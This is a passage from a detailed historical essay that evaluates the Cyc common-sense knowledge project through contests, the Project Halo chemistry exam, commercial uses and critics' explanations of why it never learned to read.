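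George Mason's system learned rules from an expert who worked through examples and explained them. Its knowledge base grew from 11,841 statements to 20,324 in two weeks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each statement linked just two things, so these were probably easier to produce than typical Cyc rules. Still, a system without Cyc's huge knowledge base could grow quickly in one subject.

### How much existing knowledge was reused

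If existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to add, a team that starts with a good knowledge base should have less to write. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues studied this during the program's first year and reported the results in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (1999). They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much the teams used it.

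They measured reuse as *k/n*, where *n* is the number of terms or axioms a task needs and *k* is the number of those already in an existing knowledge base. SRI, which was on SAIC's team, applied the same measure to its own knowledge base for the crisis questions. That knowledge base grew to about 30,000 axioms over two years. The figures in Chaudhri and colleagues' summary differ somewhat from those in their detailed results.

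| Where the existing knowledge came from | Reuse, summary | Reuse, detailed overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| The upper ontology derived from Cyc | About 15% | 16% |
| The knowledge base at the end of the first year | About 35% | 21% |
| The knowledge base just before the final tests | About 80% | 62% |

Both sets show the same pattern, in which recent work on the same subject was far more useful than Cyc's general concepts. How much time this saved depends on how long it takes to find and understand something that already exists. Suppose it takes a quarter as long as writing it from scratch:

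- At 16 percent reuse, the work takes 0.84 + (0.16 × 0.25) = 0.88 of the original time, a saving of 12 percent.
- At 62 percent reuse, it takes 0.38 + (0.62 × 0.25) ≈ 0.54, a saving of 46 percent.

The higher figure, like Lenat's experiment with copying the network about medicine, supports the idea that existing knowledge makes *closely related* knowledge easier to add. A knowledge pump that works across all subjects must also make it much easier to add knowledge about new ones, and 12 percent is only a small help.

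In Cyc's defense, the released upper ontology was mostly a vocabulary, with no if-then rules, so SRI could not reuse any of the rules that make up much of Cyc's common sense. The ontology did very well on general subjects, and already had every term SRI needed for time and for paths such as pipelines. It had "weapon" but not "ballistic missile", as one would expect of a general resource.

Some of the difficulty came from fitting one team's knowledge into another's system. In *Using Prior Knowledge* (2000), Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues presented reuse as a possible way to reduce the cost of building a new knowledge base. To reuse the ontology, SRI's engineers had to translate it, understand it, extract the part they wanted and rewrite some of it for their own inference engine. They kept 2,544 of the ontology's 16,434 axioms and thought that agreeing on the rest would have wasted effort.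 They also noticed that knowledge engineers prefer their own way of representing things, even when it adds nothing to the system.

Aitken (1998), who extended the same ontology for the Edinburgh team, argued that reuse depended on the designers recording the reasons for their choices, and that the ontology would benefit from reorganization. Users of ResearchCyc made a similar complaint more than a decade later. The effort of learning someone else's system can easily cancel a 12 percent saving.

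SRI's work also shows a weakness of grading systems by their answers. One question was whether two national interests agree or compete. SRI first used a rule that two interests agree if the same kind of action serves both. The experts objected that countries impose economic sanctions for many purposes, some of which conflict. The engineers then tried a rule that two interests agree if they are close together in the system's classification. They considered this rule just as flawed, but the experts liked its answers better.

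### Letting subject experts enter the knowledge

DARPA's next program, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to remove the need for logicians. Subject experts without training in logic entered what they knew by answering questions in English in Cycorp's KRAKEN or by assembling diagrams from ready-made components in SRI's SHAKEN. In one evaluation, they worked from about ten pages of a biology textbook, and the organizers tested the resulting knowledge bases with questions.

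The program therefore returned to the 1985 goal of a large, lightly trained staff. Cyc had continued without one by relying on specialists, but this meant its growth depended on a few dozen people.

Ten pages are a small sample, and the questions didn't come from an established examination with known human scores. The program also didn't settle whether experts could do without engineers. When Vulcan planned the second phase of Project Halo, it set aside 30 months to find out whether tools could let scientists build knowledge bases with less and less help.

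Even complete success would have been weak evidence for the reading forecast, because a biologist typing facts into KRAKEN is still doing hand entry.

### The chemistry examination

Vulcan eventually wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a system that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. As a first step, it gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of an introductory college chemistry textbook. One team was Cycorp, another was the German company Ontoprise, and the third was SRI working with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Vulcan privately set the standard so high that it expected the test to expose the weaknesses of all three systems.

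Ontoprise started from scratch and wrote 41 chemical concepts and 345 axioms for answering questions, plus some rules for explaining the answers. SRI's team represented about 150 laws and 65 terms, using a small library of general concepts. Cycorp took 6,000 concepts from OpenCyc and 8,000 from the full Cyc, and added 1,000 new ones. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either rival's.

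The examination had 100 new questions, modeled on the Advanced Placement test that American high-school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages by hand, and a committee checked that they had not added extra help. Vulcan then ran the systems on sealed computers. Three chemistry professors graded 168 parts, giving each up to one point for the answer and up to one for the explanation.

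| Section | Parts | Correctness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp just above 50% |
| Detailed answers, mostly calculations | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| Free-form questions | 38 | SRI clearly ahead |
| Whole examination | 168 | SRI slightly ahead of Ontoprise, Ontoprise slightly ahead of Cycorp |

Most graders gave all three systems more than 40 percent for correctness. Vulcan considered this comparable to a 3 on the test's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82. UT Austin's project page, *Project Halo*, concluded that the pilot had proved that developers could build knowledge systems quickly with existing technology, and that these systems could do very well on hard new questions. UT Austin was on the winning team, and its conclusion is generous for systems that missed about half the marks. But the teams did build their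 systems impressively fast, and Ontoprise did so without any stored common sense.

Cycorp lost some multiple-choice marks because of how Cyc answered. When Cyc couldn't prove any option right, it tried to prove options wrong, and it sometimes submitted several letters, for which the graders gave no credit. Matching its rivals in that section would have earned about nine more marks, or 5 percent of the total. That might have changed the ranking, so the ranking matters less than the fact that a knowledge base a hundred times larger brought no measurable advantage.

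All three systems scored lower for their explanations than for their answers, and the professors found Cyc's explanations the hardest to understand. SRI and Ontoprise used sentences that people had written for particular rules. Cyc generated its English automatically from the steps of a proof, a method that in principle works for any subject. But its explanations included every bit of arithmetic, and some ran to more than 16 pages. The professors rarely found mistakes in them, but complained that the chemistry was hard to find.

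Cyc was also the slowest of the three systems. Ontoprise's system finished in about two hours, SRI's in five and Cyc in more than twelve, after a memory fault crashed its server. After the teams improved their systems and ran the test again, Ontoprise's time fell to 9 minutes and SRI's to 30, while Cyc took about 27 hours. Part of the difference came from the size of Cyc's knowledge base, which slowed the system even when the extra knowledge didn't improve its answers.

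### What a page cost and where the systems failed

Each team spent roughly $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. The project's leaders thought this cost had to fall a great deal before anyone could build a Digital Aristotle. At Liu's figure of $100,000 per person-year, a page took about 20 working days. If a page has five paragraphs, each took four days, whereas in the 1985 plan Lenat and colleagues had expected one paragraph a day.

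The early estimate is closer to the Halo price than one might expect. Chemistry calculations are harder to encode than a typical encyclopedia paragraph, and the Halo price also included software for explaining the answers. The comparison is still evidence against a falling cost per fact, because Cycorp already had a knowledge base it had spent 18 years building.

After the examination, the teams looked for the cause of every lost point. One common cause was that engineers had misunderstood the chemistry or described it at the wrong level of detail. SRI had reduced this problem by hiring four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws before the engineers encoded the material. The other teams said they would do the same next time. Other problems the teams identified were the poor explanations and the difficulty of keeping a system fast as it grows.

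Five questions defeated all three systems. One asked for the acidity (pH) of a very weak solution of phenol, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's strength by its concentration and takes the square root to get the concentration of hydrogen ions:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is a pH of about 7.4

But a pH above 7 means that a solution is alkaline, and phenol is an acid. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself. Including them gives a more sensible result:

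√(10⁻¹⁴ + 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, which is a pH of about 6.97

A good student notices that the first result is impossible and works out which assumption failed. To do the same, a system has to reason about its own method as well as about phenol. Another of the five questions was about how the small 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of it. The systems had the facts they needed but no procedure for comparing them.

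The phenol question fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that strategies for reasoning are just more knowledge, since a chemist could write down when the shortcut fails. The question about the two 3s is harder to reconcile with that view, because more chemical facts would not have helped, and someone had to notice that a way of reasoning was missing and then design it.

### Using Cyc to reject absurd answers

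IBM's PIQUANT system searched large collections of text for answers to factual questions. IBM entered it in TREC, an annual competition run by the US government's standards institute. PIQUANT found candidate answers without Cyc, then used Cyc to check whether some of them, mainly quantities, were plausible. For instance, if a search gave 300 tons as the weight of a wolf, a system with a rough idea of the size of animals could reject that answer.

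Checking answers this way is much closer to what Lenat wanted common sense for than a chemistry examination is. It also shows how hard it is for common sense to raise a total score. The checker helps only when the top answer is absurd and the next one is right. Suppose 10 percent of questions ask for a quantity, half of the top answers to these are wrong, a fifth of the wrong ones are absurd, and the right answer comes next after half of the absurd ones. A perfect checker would correct 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, of all the answers. Users might value this more than an equal number of other corrections, because absurd mistakes damage trust, but a competition counts every wrong answer the same.

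### Whether specialist tests are fair to common sense

Lenat meant common sense for situations that a specialist program's builders had not foreseen, and he never claimed it would win chemistry examinations. Halo deliberately left out most of these situations, which made it a narrow test of Cyc's general knowledge. Vulcan chose its chapters partly because they were fairly self-contained and didn't require systems to understand diagrams or reason about uncertainty.

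The results partly fit this defense. Cyc did best on the Gulf crisis, which needed broad knowledge, and worse on bridges and chemistry, which needed depth. Some questions in Halo's free-form section called for a little common sense, and the organizers were surprised that Cyc didn't do better on them. But that section had only 38 parts, and few depended on everyday knowledge, so this is weak evidence against Cyc.

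The defense is weaker for the claim that knowledge makes further knowledge cheaper to encode, because the savings should appear in specialist subjects too. If chemistry rests on general ideas about substances and processes, as the encyclopedia entry on coke did, Cycorp should have been able to encode it more cheaply than a team starting from nothing, or better for the same money. Ontoprise started from nothing, spent about as much and did slightly better. Cycorp had also not yet shown that it could merge its new chemistry back into the full Cyc, which it would have to do for one project's work to help the next.

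One experiment can't rule out a benefit that appears only over many projects, and some of the people involved remained convinced that a broad store of knowledge was worth having. Vinay Chaudhri worked on SRI's Halo team, and Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard worked on Cycorp's. More than twenty years later, all three co-wrote *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which called for a new resource reminiscent of Cyc.

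Comparing Cyc with other systems mixes the effect of its knowledge with the effects of differences in staff, software and preparation. Running Cyc on the same unfamiliar questions with and without its general assertions would measure how those assertions affect its answers. Timing two groups of staff as they encoded the same new subject, with only one group allowed to use the existing knowledge base, would measure its effect on encoding time. Nobody ran either experiment on the full Cyc in the DARPA contests or Halo.

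## Whether other systems came to be built on Cyc

Lenat wanted other programs to run on Cyc, so its adoption is a better test of his hopes than its contest results. In 1990, he and Guha described different levels of success. "Better" meant that researchers in symbolic AI, who represent knowledge as explicit statements, would not want to be without a copy of Cyc. "Best" meant that nobody in 2015 would buy a machine without common sense, and that Cyc would be the foundation for that common sense.

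### Researchers and the free versions

OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, was released in 2002. *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc* (Bergman, 2017) reported that it grew from about 47,000 concepts in version 0.9 to 239,000 in the last version, from mid-2012. At its fullest, the package also had an inference engine, a browser for the knowledge base and documentation for programmers. *Announcing OpenCyc release 0.7 for Linux and Windows* (De Oliveira, 2005) offered that version as a basis for "a wide variety of intelligent applications". Researchers could also get ResearchCyc, a larger version. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek et al., 2006) presented both as background knowledge for reasoning about many subjects.

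People downloaded OpenCyc at least 60,000 times, and perhaps more than 100,000, or about 4,000 to 7,000 times a year over 15 years. One person could account for several of those downloads. Bergman also described OpenCyc as a common reference in research papers, but citing a system takes much less commitment than building on it.

The best evidence for "better" comes from Northwestern University. The Qualitative Reasoning Group's *NextKB* is a free knowledge base that combines OpenCyc's concepts with dictionaries and the group's own work on vision and space. The group reports using material from OpenCyc or ResearchCyc in almost all its projects over several decades, and in 2023 its leader, Ken Forbus, still considered Cyc the most expressive knowledge base. But even these very committed users wanted Cyc's concepts more than its inference engine, and they run the material on their own engine,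 which relies more heavily on analogy.

Bergman was another serious user. He helped develop UMBEL, a vocabulary for linking information on the web, and took about 99 percent of it from OpenCyc. For his next project, KBpedia, he kept some of OpenCyc's classifications but replaced its whole upper structure, because he disagreed with how Cyc treated events and physical objects. KBpedia was unaffected when Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in March 2017.

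Cycorp said that OpenCyc had been an "experiment" and that people confused it with the full Cyc. Bergman doubted that this was the whole reason for ending it. Senior staff had told people the previous summer that a major new release was imminent, several of OpenCyc's early advocates had left, and the foundation that promoted it had closed in 2015. According to later accounts, ResearchCyc ended around 2019.

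Many people who might have used Cyc never did. Wolfram, whose company builds software that computes with facts about the world, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, thought Cyc's biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary, and wrote that most young AI researchers had never heard of it. Ernest Davis judged in 2016 that most AI researchers, including specialists in knowledge representation, regarded Cyc as a failure.

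The "better" outcome therefore didn't happen. Some researchers in symbolic AI valued Cyc for decades, but most worked without a copy, both before and after Cycorp withdrew the free version. Under the scoring rules, this is a disappointed hope rather than a missed forecast, because Lenat and Guha set no firm date.

### The Cleveland Clinic

Cycorp's most fully documented application answers heart researchers' questions about a clinic's past patients. One question was whether surgeons had ever replaced a mitral valve with a certain aortic valve inserted backwards, and how often infections followed. Ogbuji, Blackstone and Pierce (2007) explained that the clinic's records were hard to search because they were scattered over many special-purpose databases. A researcher had to explain the question to a medically trained intermediary, who passed it to a database specialist, and the three often went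 back and forth several times.

*Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that did the intermediaries' work. The researcher types a question in English. The program picks out terms such as "aortic valve replacement" and lists short statements with blanks, such as one saying that a surgeon implanted a certain model of valve. The researcher selects the relevant statements, and Cyc joins them into a single formal query and sends it to the databases.

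Common sense helps Cyc work out which blanks refer to the same thing when it joins statements. A valve and an operation can't fill the same blank, because a valve is a physical object and an operation is an event. The person with a patient number could be the person who had the operation, since both are human. Cyc can also conclude that the patient isn't the surgeon. Nobody had to write these rules for the clinic, and listing every allowed combination of statements in advance would have been impossible. This is close to what Lenat had in mind in 1984, except that the program didn't really read the questions. Lenat and colleagues considered accurate parsing of complex medical questions well beyond the state of the art, so the researcher had to choose from a list.

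The program seems to have saved a great deal of time, though the published figures differ.

| Source | Before | With Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat and colleagues, most queries | 1 to 10 weeks | 5 to 50 minutes |
| Lenat and colleagues, email logs of 900 queries | About a month on average | Not given |
| Cycorp, 2021 | Two weeks on average | 2 to 5 minutes |

The clinic went from about 300 new queries a year to more than 2,000 a week. That would be a 350-fold increase, but many of the later queries belonged to fixed sets that the clinic reran for its regular reports. Some of the gain also came from letting researchers query the databases directly. The clinic would have had to try a well-designed query program without Cyc to find out how much came from common sense.

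### The 95 percent figure

According to later accounts, Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the clinic project had needed 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. In 2010 he and his colleagues had put the addition at about 2 percent. The two percentages are consistent if the knowledge base grew in between, since 2 percent of the roughly 5 million assertions Cyc had around 2010 is 100,000. But 120,000 assertions is a lot of work for a "slight" extension, since at eight minutes each they would take one person eight years.

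The 95 percent figure is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful in a specialist subject. It is plausible because the team recorded which assertions each query used and was surprised to find hundreds that staff had entered before the project began in 2007. Any estimate of how much work this reuse saved depends on how Lenat counted.

Suppose that each of 1,000 queries uses the same 190 old assertions, plus 10 new ones that no other query needs. Within each query, 95 percent of the assertions were already in Cyc. But all the queries together use 190 old assertions and 10,000 new ones, so the old share is less than 2 percent if each assertion is counted once. A rival team starting from nothing would have to write only 190 more assertions than a team using Cyc. If each query used a different set of old assertions, the rival would have to write far more.

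To confirm the figure, Cycorp would need to publish a log of the assertions each query used, with their entry dates. Cyc keeps these dates, so this should be feasible. The log would also have to separate common sense from older medical knowledge. For example, Cyc had a concept for medical implants from 1999, and staff added assertions about it in most years from 2001 to 2009.

The log would still not show how much the older knowledge helped. Lenat and colleagues argued that it would be difficult and expensive to pick out the reusable assertions in advance and write them from scratch for each application. Cycorp could test this by asking a second team to build the same program without the old knowledge base.

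### Terrorism, banks and Lucid

The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which operated from 2004 to 2008, worked in much the same way as the clinic's program. It covered more than 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. In his 2018 slides, Lenat gave an example of what common sense could add to such a search. An analyst asks for attacks in which no civilians died. One report on a bombing mentions 17 fatalities, and another mentions that 17 soldiers died. Neither report is enough to answer the question alone, and neither contains the word "civilian". A program given the fact that soldiers aren't civilians can combine the reports and conclude that no civilians died.

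In another example, Cyc searched for large American cities vulnerable to an anthrax attack. It combined several databases to find cities with warm weather, few hospital beds and many animals that could carry the disease. The databases listed pullets and chickens separately. Pullets are young hens, so adding the two numbers would have counted some birds twice, a mistake an ordinary programmer could easily make. Cyc's knowledge base had the information needed to avoid it.

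Lenat also showed the arguments Cyc gave for and against the Basque group ETA having bombed trains in Madrid in 2004. An analyst still had to weigh them. Two of the arguments for were that ETA had carried out 75 percent of terrorist attacks in Spain over 30 years, and that groups based in Spain, like ETA, had carried out 98 percent. These are largely the same attacks, so an analyst who gave each argument full weight would count much of the evidence twice. The arguments against were stronger. ETA had given no warning, and it had denied responsibility, which it had never done falsely. The bombers were in fact Islamists.

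In 2016, WIRED reported that Goldman Sachs was using Cyc to monitor its computer systems. MIT Technology Review described similar work for unnamed financial firms. In one case, Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because an organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc applied the rule that people who sit next to each other usually know each other. A programmer could add this rule to ordinary software in minutes, but Cyc's advantage is that nobody had to think of it beforehand. It is hard to judge Cyc from this one case without knowing how many false alarms it raised or whether the two people had done anything wrong.

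Lucid was supposed to take Cyc to a much larger market, with projects that included a personal assistant. According to Bergman, there were reports that it would get "hundreds of millions of dollars" in venture capital, but the money never came and Lucid failed within the year.

In 2021 Cycorp counted hundreds of deployments and claimed more than half of the world's 15 largest companies as users, though it named few of them. Its programs monitored oil production for problems, predicted hospital staffing needs and checked for opioid fraud. Cycorp's best example of knowledge shared between applications was a rule that narrowing a channel raises the pressure upstream, which had been used for oil pipelines, blood vessels and traffic. Marcus pointed out that very few AI companies last as long as Cycorp, which was still in business when Lenat died in 2023.

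These applications show that customers would pay for Cyc, but they fall far short of "best". Most are programs that Cycorp built for individual customers. In 2018 Lenat was still comparing Cyc to oil and electricity and saying that it could cost-effectively underlie almost all applications. That would have required thousands of other developers to build on Cyc routinely, and they didn't.

### Common sense without Cyc

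The "Best" forecast was that machines would have common sense and would get it from Cyc. Both parts were false in 2015, when people were buying phones and computers without common sense. Lucid planned an assistant that would be less prone than Siri to foolish misunderstandings, which would have been pointless if machines already had common sense.

Lenat's slides illustrate the standard he had in mind. In "Tim was mad at Joe because he stole his lunch," Joe is the thief, but changing "because" to "so" makes Tim the thief. Every American has a mother and every American has a president, but only the president is the same person for everyone. People can eat pie with ice cream, spoons, friends or enthusiasm, and "with" means something different each time. As late as 2021, Cycorp used a pair of sentences much like those about Tim and Joe to argue that no AI could read and understand unrestricted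 text.

Such pairs, like Lenat's earlier one about the police and the demonstrators, are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a 2016 contest with pronoun problems of this kind, the best program got 58 percent right. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 got about 88 percent on a standard set of Winograd schemas, without special training for the task. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023 on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set on which people average 94 percent. Current models handle Lenat's examples routinely, and developers now rarely report Winograd scores for their leading models.

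Newer tests are designed to expose the mistakes that models still make. SimpleBench's questions resemble puzzles, but the answers depend on an everyday fact, such as that ice cubes melt in a hot frying pan. The best models scored about 42 percent in late 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 percent in November 2025. Nine people averaged 84 percent, though that figure is rough because the group was so small. Stronger models have come out since Gemini 3 Pro.

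People still disagree about whether high scores show understanding. Davis, Marcus and several colleagues accepted in 2022 that language models had beaten the Winograd schemas, but denied that the models had common sense. One reason for doubt is that many of the schemas were on the web, so a model could have learned the answers during training. Scoring sentences singly can also overstate a program's ability. A program that always picks the first person mentioned will get about half the sentences right, but never both sentences in a pair. A program that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get both sentences right in 81 percent of pairs.

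Marcus argued in 2023 that language models gave "an illusion of common sense", because a model might answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another. Lenat had made the same complaint about ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. When a patient said that his dog's mother had died, ELIZA matched the word "mother", ignored the rest, and asked him to say more about his own mother. Such failures are much harder to find in language models, which can usually handle sentences that nobody prepared them for. Their remaining mistakes show that their common sense is less reliable than their fluency suggests.

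Cyc can also show how it reached a conclusion, which a test score doesn't measure. In another of Lenat's examples, a father named Jack watches his daughter take her first step, and a moment later his expression changes. Cyc can prove that Jack had been smiling, using rules such as "parents love their children" and "a first step is a milestone". A reader can inspect every line of the proof and find the weak one, which here is a rule that people smile whenever they are happy. A language model can also write an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

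The "best" outcome, though, depends on what people could buy, and Lenat and Guha didn't require a proof with every answer. Judged by how they handle ordinary language, machines with a good deal of common sense arrived in the early 2020s. That part of the "best" outcome came true late, but the part about Cyc didn't, because the leading language models got their common sense from training on text and other data. Even Marcus, who thought Cyc would come to seem more important in hindsight, didn't expect anyone to use it as a drop-in replacement for those models.

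## Why the threshold was not reached

Cyc passed ten million assertions by 2016 and still couldn't learn by reading. In 1990 Lenat and Guha had written that a failure might show whether, and how, the symbolic approach to AI was flawed. In 1997 the philosopher Jack Copeland objected that the project might collapse simply because the task was so hard, which would leave everyone "little the wiser" about its assumptions.

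Critics have offered at least six explanations. The failure would be expected under any of them, so the way to judge between them is to check their other predictions.

### Skill that can't be written down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since 1965, made Cyc a main target when he reissued his best-known book as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He argued in it that everyday understanding is mostly know-how, which people acquire through practice, and that no collection of facts and rules can replace it.

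One of Dreyfus's examples is gift-giving in a society that the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu described. Returning an identical object immediately is an insult, so the return gift has to be different and come later. How much later is a matter of style, and people who grew up there simply see what is appropriate. Cyc's staff could have entered a rule about waiting, but a skilled giver can also invent a new kind of gift or a new occasion for one, which others recognize afterwards as right. Dreyfus thought a database of existing customs would not be enough to understand a story about such a gift.

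Dreyfus also argued that Cyc would have trouble finding the relevant facts. For example, a baseball manager might have a computer that holds every player's record. During a day game, the manager replaces a batter with one who has a lower average but does better in day games. The new batter also does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher is left-handed. The manager can't learn from more statistics which of these facts matters most. According to Dreyfus, people find relevant information more easily as they learn more about a situation, while a program that searches through facts takes longer when it has more of them.

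This prediction is more specific than a prediction of failure, and some evidence supports it. In 1994 Pratt saw Cyc get stuck searching, and Cyc was by far the slowest system in the Halo chemistry test. Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned to deal with slow searches by entering more knowledge. Dreyfus replied that rules about how to search were just more facts for the program to search, and might make the problem worse.

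Dreyfus and Lenat also appeared in a television series, *The Machine That Changed the World*, in which Lenat gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success. The program presented Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample to Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. She had been blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Dreyfus objected that she still had feelings, a body that moved around in the world and long experience of talking to people. She may have needed all of these to understand the books.

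Language models are a better test than Madeleine because they have no body, and they now handle Lenat's examples routinely. That is strong evidence against the idea that a program needs a body to get common sense from text. It is much weaker evidence against Dreyfus's other claim, that people can't write common sense down as facts and rules, because a language model stores what it learns in billions of numerical weights without anyone having to state it.

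### Meaning, use and the physical world

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that the meaning of a representation depends on its context and use, and that Lenat and Feigenbaum had relied too heavily on explicit statements. For example, "the meeting starts in ten minutes" is useful only to someone who knows when the speaker said it and can get to the meeting.

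Lenat's remedy was to write the context down as well. In 1998 he divided it into twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic. Cyc could then record that Ronald Reagan is president in the context of the United States in 1985. This handles many cases but does not fully answer Smith's objection, because a program must also determine which of the described contexts it is in.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system's representations have to be grounded in the physical world through sensing and acting. He built robots that responded directly to their surroundings without a central store of facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that Cyc needed only descriptions of perception, emotion and movement detailed enough for it to reason about people who had them. According to Liu (2025), Lenat dismissed the alternative as a "mystical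 worship of physical embodiment".

The success of language models counts against Brooks's requirement, at least for common sense expressed in words. It fits Smith's view better, since a model learns from billions of examples of people using words for some purpose. A CycL symbol, by contrast, gets its meaning only from its links to other symbols and whatever its English name suggests to the staff.

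### Deduction and slow searches

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked the use of logic in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Supporters of logic wanted to write down what people know first and work out how programs would use it later. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if a large part of reasoning is deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Someone who suspects the battery when a car won't start isn't deducing that it's dead, because the starter motor might be broken instead. If most everyday reasoning is like this, checking what follows logically from a set of axioms does little to show whether they are the right ones.

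McDermott was criticizing a position he had once held, as Reichgelt (1987) noted. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the critique. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They compared him to a child who has good reasons to stop believing in Santa Claus but asks people to find flaws in those reasons.

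McDermott's argument applies only partly to Cyc. Its builders used defaults, weighed arguments for and against a conclusion, and hoped to add analogies, so they never relied on strict deduction alone. But they wrote down most of the knowledge before they had a program that could use it to read, and McDermott objected to working in that order.

McDermott was also one of several people who reviewed Lenat and Guha's book on Cyc in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1993. The dblp bibliography also lists reviews by John Sowa and Mark Tuttle. Tuttle's review also covered Ernest Davis's textbook on common-sense knowledge. In a 26-page reply, Guha and Lenat defended, among other things, their decision to stop attaching numerical certainties to assertions.

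They also wrote that Cyc's most promising short-term uses were "mundane", such as smarter spreadsheets, directed marketing and better access to mixed databases. This was a good forecast, and the Cleveland Clinic's program is a clear example of better database access. But Cyc could do such work without learning to read, so the forecast's success doesn't support the theory of the knowledge pump.

Copeland thought the fundamentals were weaker than Lenat and Guha believed. The two had written that only 20 percent of the remaining effort needed to go into thinking further about them. Copeland examined their treatment of substances, causes, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem (how to work out what an action leaves unchanged) and found the solutions disappointing.

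Another difficulty is that correct deductions can take too long to find. Designers can't combine a logical language that can express anything people say with an inference engine that finds every valid conclusion quickly. Lenat chose an expressive language, gave up on finding every conclusion, and tried to make the search fast enough.

A general search slows down as knowledge grows because more rules can apply at each step. If ten rules could apply at each step, a ten-step argument has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible paths. If a larger knowledge base raises the number of applicable rules to 20, there are 20¹⁰ paths, or about ten trillion. Doubling the choices at each step makes the search about a thousand times as long. A good search skips most of these paths, but it needs some way to identify them.

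Cyc's programmers wrote specialized modules for common kinds of inference. To conclude that a horse isn't a barn, for instance, a module can look up whether animals and buildings are categories that never overlap, instead of running a general search. Cyc had two such modules in 1986, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general engine ran only when the others failed. By 2007 the staff had noticed that Cyc worked faster without it, and they reportedly switched it off in 2010.

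This history supports Dreyfus's view that searching would become a serious obstacle. It also gives some support to Lenat's remedy, since Cyc remained usable with more than 25 million assertions. But programmers had to keep building ways to control the search, which undermines the claim that intelligence needs no new control structure. A former employee wrote on an internet forum that much of what Cyc produced for customers came from hand-written algorithms, and that Lenat often believed Cyc had worked the answers out from general principles. This is one person's account, but it fits the growing number of modules.

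Wolfram concluded that Cyc had at least shown the importance of going beyond logic alone. But slow inference only partly explains Cyc's failure to read. In the web-search experiments, many of the errors came from misunderstanding a name or phrase that a faster engine would also have misunderstood.

### Getting from English to logic

Liu identifies the translation from English into CycL as the obstacle. Lenat expected translation to improve as Cyc gained common sense. If Liu is right, Cyc would still read English badly even with a much larger knowledge base, and it did. The 1994 parsing results and the 2005 web searches measured different things, so they can't show a trend, but in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described Cyc's grasp of language as often not good enough.

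Liu found only four published examples of Cyc translating an English sentence into CycL, all fairly simple. One was "Bill Clinton sleeps." A sentence like this doesn't test whether common sense helps, since there is hardly anything in it to misunderstand.

Liu also argues that Lenat's last proposal conflicted with his own theory:

1. Lenat held that translating between human languages takes common sense.
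2. Since about 2000, Cyc had been able to turn CycL into stilted English by following fixed rules, which takes almost none.
3. If a system translates Japanese into CycL and then into English, nearly all the common sense must therefore go into the first half.
4. Lenat held that neural networks trained from scratch have no common sense.
5. In 2023 he and Marcus proposed that a neural network translate human language into CycL.

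If the network can do this well, the fourth claim is false. Lenat could have answered that Cyc would correct the network's mistakes and so supply the missing common sense. That would remove the contradiction only if Cyc could recognize most of the mistakes, but in the earlier experiments it disproved very few false claims.

The software company ABBYY had a similar experience. In the 1990s it began building a translation system that would convert each sentence into a language-independent description of its meaning, and spent over $80 million on it. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it couldn't compete with Google's statistical translation. Liu suspects that much of what sentences convey can't be put into such a notation. ABBYY's failure is consistent with this, but it could equally mean that the notation was adequate and the conversion too difficult.

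There is good evidence that translation was the bottleneck, though it is less clear why. A defender of Lenat's theory could say that Cyc translated badly because it still lacked knowledge. But the number of assertions grew thirtyfold without Cyc becoming a fluent reader, so the defender would need to estimate how much more knowledge would be enough.

### A small, closed company with customers to serve

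Other explanations concern how the project was run, not its theory. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved it in the direction it needed to go. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million, including $25 million from the military. In 2003 Cycorp received $9.8 million from Total Information Awareness, a US government surveillance program, for work that included a prototype database. This money kept the company in business, but the work it paid for took up staff time.

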